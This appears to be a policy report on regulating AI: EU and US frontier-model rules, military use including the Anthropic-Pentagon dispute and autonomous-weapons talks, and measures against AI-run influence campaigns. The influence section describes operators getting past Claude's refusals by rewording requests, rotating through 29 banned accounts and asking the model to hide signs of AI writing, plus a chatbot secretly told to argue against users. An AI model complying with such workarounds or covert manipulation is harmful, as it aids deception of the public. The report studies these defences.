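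The EU's limit on computing operations excludes most models that control robots. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token in its training data. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the starting point for the robot model π0.7, on about 4 trillion tokens. This took 6 × 4 billion × 4 trillion, or about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the limit. The robot training adds to this total, but probably not enough to reach the limit. The Commission can still designate models below the limit.

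### California and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making false statements about its risks, but the law doesn't set a fixed safety standard that developers must meet.

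The law has little effect on influence campaigns, which rarely meet its definition of catastrophic risk, but it could cover robots in an extreme case. The definition includes an AI model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder or assault if a person did it, as long as the harm is large enough. Lawful federal activity is exempt, so the law doesn't apply when the Pentagon lawfully uses a model to choose targets.

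Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026, but members had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change release decisions the most, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

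If models needed a regulator's approval before release, the developer would no longer make the final decision, but the regulator would still need a way to judge each risk. Without good tests for influence campaigns, robotics or military advice, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's evidence or refuse models on little more than suspicion. Inspectors inside a company could at least see the failed tests and internal disagreements that a published report may leave out.

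### Voluntary government testing

Government institutes already test some models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation get early access through agreements with developers, but neither can block a release. In late 2024, when the American institute had a different name, the two jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Institute staff can bring government expertise that companies lack, and developers can fix the problems the staff find without waiting for a law.

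These institutes give some attention to influence operations. The UK institute funded the experiments in which models out-persuaded expert debaters, but this was research, not a condition for any release. When institutes from several countries tested AI agents together, they concentrated instead on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

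Voluntary arrangements also depend on companies keeping their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised to publish with major models. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. California's law now requires a report at release for the models it covers, but developers can still choose whether to take part in a government institute's tests.

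## What rules limit military use of general-purpose AI and robots?

The rules that apply when a company releases a general-purpose model hardly cover military use, which is limited instead by international law, national policy, export controls and the terms companies attach to their products. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and an army that wants a general-purpose model to sort intelligence or propose targets can usually get one.

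| Limit | Whom it binds | What it forbids | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States and armed groups | Indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks, attacks on civilians | Violations are hard to prove, and no rule covers autonomy itself |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US military | Most autonomous weapons without senior approval | The Pentagon can waive or rewrite it |
| EU AI Act | Civilian developers and users | Nothing in purely military use | Leaves armed forces out |
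| Export controls | Sellers | Unlicensed sales of listed goods | Resale, and software that is already public |
| Company terms | Customers who accept them | Whatever the contract lists | The company may not see a breach, and the buyer can go elsewhere |

### The law of war

The law of war applies to every weapon, including one that runs on AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. These duties fall on people, so a commander who launches a drone that can't tell a barracks from a school is responsible for the result, even though a program chose the target.

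Proving a violation is much harder. After the drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to infer from missing antennas and stored code that no operator had picked the target. A prosecutor would also need to show what the commander knew about the software. Legal checks on new weapons are also less reliable for general-purpose models, because developers replace these models every few months and a check of one version is weak evidence about the next.

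### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict, and restrict where and for how long the rest may operate. In August 2026, it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

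The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes the dispute as one over observers' rights.

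The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The head of the UN's disarmament office called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay. The campaigners have the better case, since the agreement restricts no weapon that countries are building today. The members had also asked a group of experts in 2023 to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the 2026 conference, so the 2028 deadline is largely an extension of the earlier one.

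The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing law is enough. The United States argues, in part, that autonomous functions could spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. A well-designed system could do this, but armies are not obliged to buy one.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating outside it, as governments did to write treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some manufacturers and buyers, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced systems.

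Any treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs a pilot can depend on its software, which a technician can change within a day.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Maven doesn't need the review either, because an officer orders each strike.

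The directive is a department policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote. A company that wants a firmer limit would have to put it in a contract, and in January 2026 the Pentagon moved to stop companies from doing that. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes an AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

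The clause is less reassuring than it sounds because no US statute bans autonomous weapons. The only limits on "lawful" use of them are the law of war and whatever policy the Pentagon currently has.

### China and the European Union

China has told the UN that it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper lists five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that could take it beyond human expectations. The intended reading seems to be that a weapon must have all five to count. If so, the ban would restrict China very little, because few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop. It would still allow a drone that picks its own targets, as long as the drone had an off switch.

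China has gone further on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't binding, and outsiders can't check how either country's forces apply it.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Legislators excluded these systems because national security belongs to the member states and because they considered the law of war a better framework for weapons. Since the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, the Act doesn't cover image-recognition software that a company sells only to armies, but it does if the company also sells that software to the police. The maker of a general-purpose model on the open market must therefore still test the model and report incidents, but the Act doesn't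 govern what an army does with it afterwards.

Boulanin and colleagues point to a related gap in two sets of international talks, which have paid little attention to military uses of civilian AI, such as a chatbot used in targeting. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, largely excluded the question of how states might turn civilian AI into weapons, because military uses were beyond its scope. The talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on AI that armed forces develop.

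### Export controls

A government may be able to use export controls to limit what another country's army buys. Under these controls, a company needs a licence to sell listed goods abroad, and officials can refuse the licence because of the destination, the customer or the intended use.

This system suits physical goods better than model files. Advanced AI chips are expensive, come from a few factories and have to cross a border. If officials stop 90 per cent of an illegal chip order, the buyer gets a tenth of the computing power it wanted. Even if they stopped 90 per cent of attempts to download a model, one successful attempt would give the buyer a file it could copy as often as it liked. Once a developer has published the weights, there is also no seller who can refuse to supply them.

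US export rules mostly exempt published software, much as the EU rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement exempt generally available software. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to go further with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover open weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

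The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though in January 2026 it began reviewing licences for some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Such controls can slow the training of large models but do much less to limit small ones, since a robot-control model with 5 billion parameters fits on a gaming graphics card. Some hardware also gets past such controls. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, for example, contained Nvidia computers.

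Small drones mostly escape the older international controls. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, covers drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A converted hobby drone carries a few kilograms over a short distance. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, has banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes since 2023 and requires licences for certain parts. Russian and Ukrainian manufacturers have still continued to build drones from Chinese components, because the same motor can power a camera drone or an attack drone, and the exporter may not know how it will be used.

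The newest American restrictions are on imports and purchases. A 2023 law stops federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission largely stopped approving new foreign-made drone models. Members of Congress have proposed a similar purchasing ban for Chinese ground robots, including humanoids. These measures can protect Americans from spying or a sudden loss of supply, but they don't limit how the Chinese army uses Chinese robots.

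### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Company terms can be stricter than any of these rules, and in 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how well such terms hold up. The court order sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

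In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

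Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns understandable, but objected to any supplier having a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might spy or commit sabotage, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as dangerous and the second treats it as indispensable.

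Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Claude was still running inside Maven when the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February.

The government's case rests mainly on control and trust. It says a supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon might alter a model or let it fail at a critical moment. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a milder argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. Such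 concerns are a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude for its accounting.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and by then neither side disputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the military has installed it.

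On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had stressed at the hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable, and that one called them "a fundamental black box". But models from Anthropic's rivals are unpredictable too. If unpredictability were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any of them whenever it liked, so the case against Claude in particular still depends on distrust of the company.

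Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In September, before the case was resolved, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

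Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not keep AI out of autonomous weapons. Lin wrote in the order that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute reached a crisis. The agreement bars using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the Pentagon could loosen that limit by changing its policy.

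Anthropic's terms were also weaker in practice than the dispute over them suggests. The company can't enforce them technically and can't directly see how the military uses Claude. The military version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The terms also covered only two uses. Throughout the dispute, they allowed the military to use Claude to rank a thousand targets for officers to approve, however little time the officers had.

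### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robot companies pledged in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The six were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also called on governments to act, but said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves.

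A pledge like this binds only the companies that sign it. A customer can mount a gun on a robot after delivery, and although the maker can then refuse repairs and updates, the robot still works. DJI opposes any combat use of its drones, but they have flown over Ukraine for years. Software is even harder to restrict. Open Robotics develops ROS, which anyone can use under its open licences, and ROS has a military branch.

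Foundation Future Industries builds its humanoid robot, Phantom, for military work, and its founders argue that it is better to send a robot into danger than a soldier. That is hard to dispute for jobs like carrying supplies under fire. The argument is weaker for armed robots, because it applies only to the lives of the side that owns them. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may also find it easier to start a fight.

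### A roadmap for roboticists

Much of the relevant work takes place in universities, which contracts and safety frameworks don't cover. Righetti and Boulanin note that robotics has no regulation specific to its dual-use research and little guidance on it. They propose education, risk assessment, limits on sharing high-risk material, and red lines.

Education is the easiest measure to introduce, because a single lecturer can start immediately. Righetti and Boulanin want dual-use risks taught in core robotics courses, for example when students design a robot for a particular job, instead of in a separate ethics class that feels unrelated to engineering. This should help well-meaning engineers notice risks they would have missed, but it won't affect anyone who wants to build a weapon.

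They suggest that funders ask for a risk assessment before they pay for a project, that journals review it along with the paper, and that professional societies give awards for good ones. Awards would be simple to introduce but would probably attract people who already care about risk. A funder's requirement would reach every applicant, though applicants could end up copying their assessments from each other.

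Betaflight, the free flight-control program, shows the uses and limits of their three-by-three matrix. Likelihood of misuse is 3, the maximum, because the software is mature and wartime drone makers already use it. Severity is perhaps 2 for one drone, which gives a score of 3 × 2 = 6. The table adds other cases, and all the scores are illustrative judgements.

| Project | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Label in the grid | Label in the legend |
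|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betaflight, judged by one drone | 3 | 2 | 6 | High | Medium and high |
| Betaflight, judged over a whole war | 3 | 3 | 9 | High | High |
| Theoretical paper on drone swarms | 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium | Low |
| New person-following package, open to all | 3 | 2 | 6 | High | Medium and high |
| The same package, for vetted users only | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium | Medium |

The legend puts a score of 6 in two bands, and it labels a 3 low where the grid labels it medium. Four of the nine cells score 3 or 6, so these contradictions would come up often. An easy fix is to make 1 and 2 low, 3 and 4 medium, and 6 and 9 high, which matches the grid.

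A harder problem is that the matrix has no baseline. Betaflight scores at least 6 whether or not its maintainers withdraw it, while vetting the users of a new person-following package could lower the likelihood. The matrix also doesn't specify whose losses count, so a Ukrainian and a Russian could score the same flight software very differently.

To limit sharing, Righetti and Boulanin suggest that preprint servers, journals and conferences screen papers for serious risks, as two preprint servers in biology and medicine already do. They also suggest that code repositories ask users of risky projects to prove who they are and explain what they want the code for. They compare these checks with those that companies making DNA to order run on their customers. The comparison is imperfect, since a DNA company makes a physical product for each order, while the first approved user of a program can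 pass it to everyone else. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that screening could also become a pretext for companies or governments to close off research. Their modest suggestion that a professional body should record real cases of misuse may be the most useful, because nobody currently knows which kinds of open robotics work armed groups exploit.

The most ambitious proposal is for roboticists to agree on red lines, meaning uses they consider unacceptable, and write them into their licences. Anyone who broke the terms could lose access and updates, be blacklisted or be sued. Such terms could apply in every country at once, without waiting for the UN. Agreement would be difficult, since states have failed to settle the same question for more than a decade, so Righetti and Boulanin suggest that individuals and companies start by setting red lines for their own work. Licence terms won't deter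 an armed group, but they might deter a drone manufacturer with civilian customers if a breach meant losing the updates its products need to fly.

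## What can limit AI-run influence campaigns?

An influence campaign needs accounts, outlets and an audience, so AI developers, platforms, investigators and governments can interfere with it at several stages. There is good evidence that these efforts remove many accounts, but much less evidence that they reduce a campaign's influence.

| Measure | Stage it acts on | If the operator runs an open-weight model |
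|---|---|---|
| Refusals and bans by AI developers | Planning, personas, content | No effect |
| Identity checks by platforms | Opening accounts | Unchanged |
| Takedowns by platforms | Posting, replying, adapting | Mostly unchanged |
| Labels and provenance marks | The moment a reader sees the content | Operator can leave the marks out |
| Public exposure | Fake personas and outlets | Investigators have fewer clues |
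| Sanctions | Money, staff, web hosting | Unchanged |
| Preparation of the public | The audience's reaction | Unchanged |

### Refusals and bans

When a model refuses a request, the operator can reword it, switch models or do the work by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul company that used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Claude refused several requests, including one involving a document it had identified as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In a campaign in the Central African Republic, a Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected someone, even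 though the campaign continued.

Operators can also return after a ban. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 invented stories. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier and also used other companies' tools to make videos.

Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic says it stopped the network before the sites could build a real audience. But the sites date from mid-2025 and the bans in the report began that December, so the network had months to find readers and mostly failed. The ban may therefore have stopped further articles but done little to reduce the network's influence.

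Developers can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, before any platform can, which gives them a lot of power. WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, quotes the objection that AI companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The operator in the Central African Republic also forged government documents, and the objection has little force against a ban on that. It has more force against Anthropic's decision to close four accounts because their users prepared material for Russian state media. Some of that work was ordinary translation and caption-writing, and a company that bans it is deciding which news organisations may use its product. Publishing the rules and the evidence, as Anthropic partly does, at least lets outsiders dispute the decision.

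Against operators who run open-weight models privately, only defences outside the model remain.

### Identity checks and takedowns

A campaign's accounts usually have to pass a check, such as entering a code sent to a phone. University of Cambridge researchers reported in 2025 that a fake account could pass this check for about 26 cents with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At those prices, verifying 1,000 accounts would cost about $260 or $4,930, so stricter checks can make a campaign several times more expensive. Even the higher price is trivial for a government, and stricter checks also make it harder for dissidents to stay anonymous.

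Platforms can remove a campaign's accounts quickly. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators went ahead without it. By the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. OpenAI found that their YouTube videos had at most four views and their most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The takedowns may have reduced the campaign's reach, but the surviving posts also drew little attention, so the campaign might have failed anyway.

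The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success because it does not measure how many people saw the posts. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which only 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, 2026). In October, it suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, Russia and China (Dominican Republic Post, *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms*, 2026).

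To find such networks, platforms look for signs of shared control. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined the apps that 43 operations used to post automatically on Twitter, which removed the operations between 2018 and 2021. Different operations used the same posting services, and some gaming apps used people's accounts to boost posts without their consent. Data about the apps improved detection modestly but consistently. This method would work whichever model wrote the text, though an agent that operates an ordinary web browser might leave less of this data behind.

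Detection errors also silence real people. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) looks for campaigns in posting schedules, but warns that ordinary institutions also keep regular hours. Even a low error rate can affect many people because most accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 200,000 are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of genuine ones would flag 180,000 fake accounts and 499,000 genuine ones.

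A platform can reduce these errors by requiring a second sign before it acts. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, the two together would catch 162,000 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,500 people. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. People would still need a quick way to appeal.

Operators can also turn a platform's enforcement against their critics. The Chinese user whose reports OpenAI read claimed that colleagues had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X restricted his account, although OpenAI couldn't confirm why. The same reports describe forged American county court documents, meant to trick a platform into removing content. AI makes such complaints and forgeries easier to produce, so a platform that counts complaints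 without checking them may help the campaign.

### Labels and provenance marks

A provenance mark records where a piece of content came from. It can be a signed record attached to the file or a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the image, sound or text. Platforms can read the mark and show a label, but they often don't. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record attached to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

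AI labels may do little to reduce persuasion even when people see and believe them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy arguments. The arguments changed support by 9.7 percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. This fits the evidence that models persuade mainly with information, since an argument doesn't become less informative when readers learn that an AI wrote it.

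Labels can also lower trust in true content. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. A newspaper that obeys the law and labels its AI translations would lose some trust, while a propagandist who leaves off the label would not. Anthropic found that operators removed metadata from their files and asked Claude to avoid the usual signs of AI-written text.

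One option is for platforms to label a post's source instead of the technology used to make it. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* studied 19 core accounts that spread Iranian messages in 15 communities on the social network Bluesky, and recommends labels for state-sponsored posts. Readers probably learn more from the label "Iranian government" than from "made with AI", but the platform first has to discover who is behind a covert account.

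### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four transparency duties, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. They cover AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, and deepfakes. Companies that offer AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial. The disclosure duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception could cover many of the articles that Iranian operators polished with ChatGPT, because real editors accepted them.

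The duties have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks, according to the law firm Cobalt, and content made before August doesn't need them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that a recent amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these duties. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

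Open-source systems must mark their output too, but someone who runs one privately can delete the code that adds the mark. Covert operators won't disclose that they used AI either. The rules will therefore mostly help platforms recognise content from commercial generators, and it is too early to know how often that will expose a campaign.

The Act's ban on manipulative AI systems has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. It covers only techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Of the cases researchers have tested, a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against its users' political views comes closest to meeting these conditions. But the one Velez and colleagues tested barely changed opinions, so a regulator would struggle to prove significant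 harm.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, or face fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Platforms must also explain removals and let users appeal, which partly addresses the worry about wrongful takedowns. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about who had been verified and partly because the company obstructed researchers' access to data.

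### American law

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register and label their material. The Act would normally cover a marketing firm that created a fake American think tank for the Israeli government, if the firm did the work in the United States. It has little effect on operators who stay abroad. In February 2025 the Justice Department also limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

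Most rules on election deepfakes come from the states, 28 of which had such laws by the end of 2025. Texas makes it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result. The false video about the Senate candidate James Talarico appeared two weeks before the vote, but Texas is unlikely to be able to prosecute a group in Russia. State laws also have to respect free speech and federal law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it restricted protected speech and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

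### Exposure and sanctions

Public exposure works best when it gives others a reason to act. Anthropic found the Russian operator in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. The campaign reached listeners through daily broadcasts on a local radio station. Anthropic could stop the operator from using its AI to write material, but it had no control over the station.

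Exposure can also give a weak campaign more attention. In June 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that spread messages against American data centres, but said it had found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It acknowledges that the operation exploited existing concerns about energy prices, but residents who share those concerns may now have to explain that they don't work for China. Publicity can also please the operators. The historian Thomas Rid, who studied leaked files from Russia's Social Design Agency, reported in 2024 that the company used Western coverage of its campaigns to show its sponsors that the campaigns were working.

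However, platforms and other developers can't look for an operator they haven't heard of. Investigators can address both concerns by immediately sharing technical details with those who can act on them, and saving wide publicity for campaigns that have already reached many people. OpenAI did roughly the opposite with the seven invented Iranian journalists. It publicised the operation but, as Antoniuk notes, did not name the publications, so readers can't check which articles to distrust.

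Sanctions have a mixed record. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023 and the United States followed in March 2024, but the campaign still had web domains in September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of them. A Moscow contractor that works for the Russian state can manage without a European bank account. Sanctions would probably hurt a commercial operator in Paris or Istanbul much more, because it needs banks and other customers.

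### Preparing the public

Short lessons can teach people to recognise manipulation. In a 2022 study, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short YouTube adverts explaining common tricks, such as emotional language. Within a day, they tested whether people could recognise one of the tricks. Across 22,632 answers, people who had seen a video recognised the trick about 5 percentage points more often than those who hadn't. The study didn't measure whether they later believed less propaganda.

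Guess and colleagues (2020) found that tips for spotting false news improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5 per cent in the United States and 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians, but had no effect in a sample from a largely rural part of northern India. Campaigns may target the people whom such tips help least. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, wrote for rural viewers with limited literacy and wanted stories simple enough that "even village people understand".

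General warnings can also make people doubt true reports. Teaching people to recognize a specific manipulation trick is safer than telling them to trust nothing, and it works the same way whether the author is a person, ChatGPT or an open-weight model.

### Who watches for foreign campaigns now

In 2025 the US government closed or shrank most of the offices that tracked foreign influence. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the national cybersecurity agency stopped its work on election disinformation, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign propaganda. In August the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Axios noted that month that the government was also doing less to debunk campaigns and warn the public.

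Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and X now do much of the public work of tracking influence campaigns, along with journalists and universities such as Clemson, whose researchers followed Storm-1516's stories. But a company chooses what to publish about its own product, and a university can't intercept messages or compel a bank to reveal who paid for a website. American officials still told The New York Times about the agent-run campaigns of September 2026, so some government monitoring continues in secret.

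Officials defended several of the cuts by saying that these offices had helped to censor Americans. A government that decides which speech counts as foreign manipulation could abuse that power, and it may also run its own influence campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese vaccine during the pandemic, and CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* discusses AI agents for offensive information operations. These are good reasons to restrict what officials may ask platforms to remove, and to apply the same rules to covert accounts run by the US and Russian governments. But an agency can trace foreign operators without interfering with anyone's lawful posts, so these concerns are weaker reasons to stop that work.

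### The data needed to measure success

Researchers can't test most of these measures because the evidence disappears with the accounts. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures* could recover only 146 of the 944 Reddit accounts named as part of a Russian operation, and could use only 96. Warren and colleagues measured the spread of Storm-1516's stories mostly by counting posts, because changes at X have made it harder for researchers to get the full text, as Jackson and Hendrix discuss.

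Platforms would have to preserve removed posts for approved researchers, along with their view counts, removal dates, successful appeals and any replacement accounts. Developers would have to share when an operator first used a model, which requests the model refused, when the operator was banned and whether they returned. Both would also have to use the same identifier for each campaign, so that researchers could match an article written with Claude to its views on Facebook.

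A count of views before and after a ban would still be misleading, because many campaigns fade by themselves. With comparable campaigns, researchers could calculate:

effect of the ban = change in the banned campaign − change in similar campaigns not yet banned

Suppose a banned campaign falls from 100,000 views a week to 40,000, while similar campaigns that investigators haven't yet found fall from 100,000 to 70,000. The ban accounts for only 30,000 of the 60,000 weekly views the banned campaign lost. Researchers shouldn't leave harmful campaigns running to create a comparison group, but they can use the delays that already occur in finding them. Platforms can test labels more directly by showing them to a random half of users.

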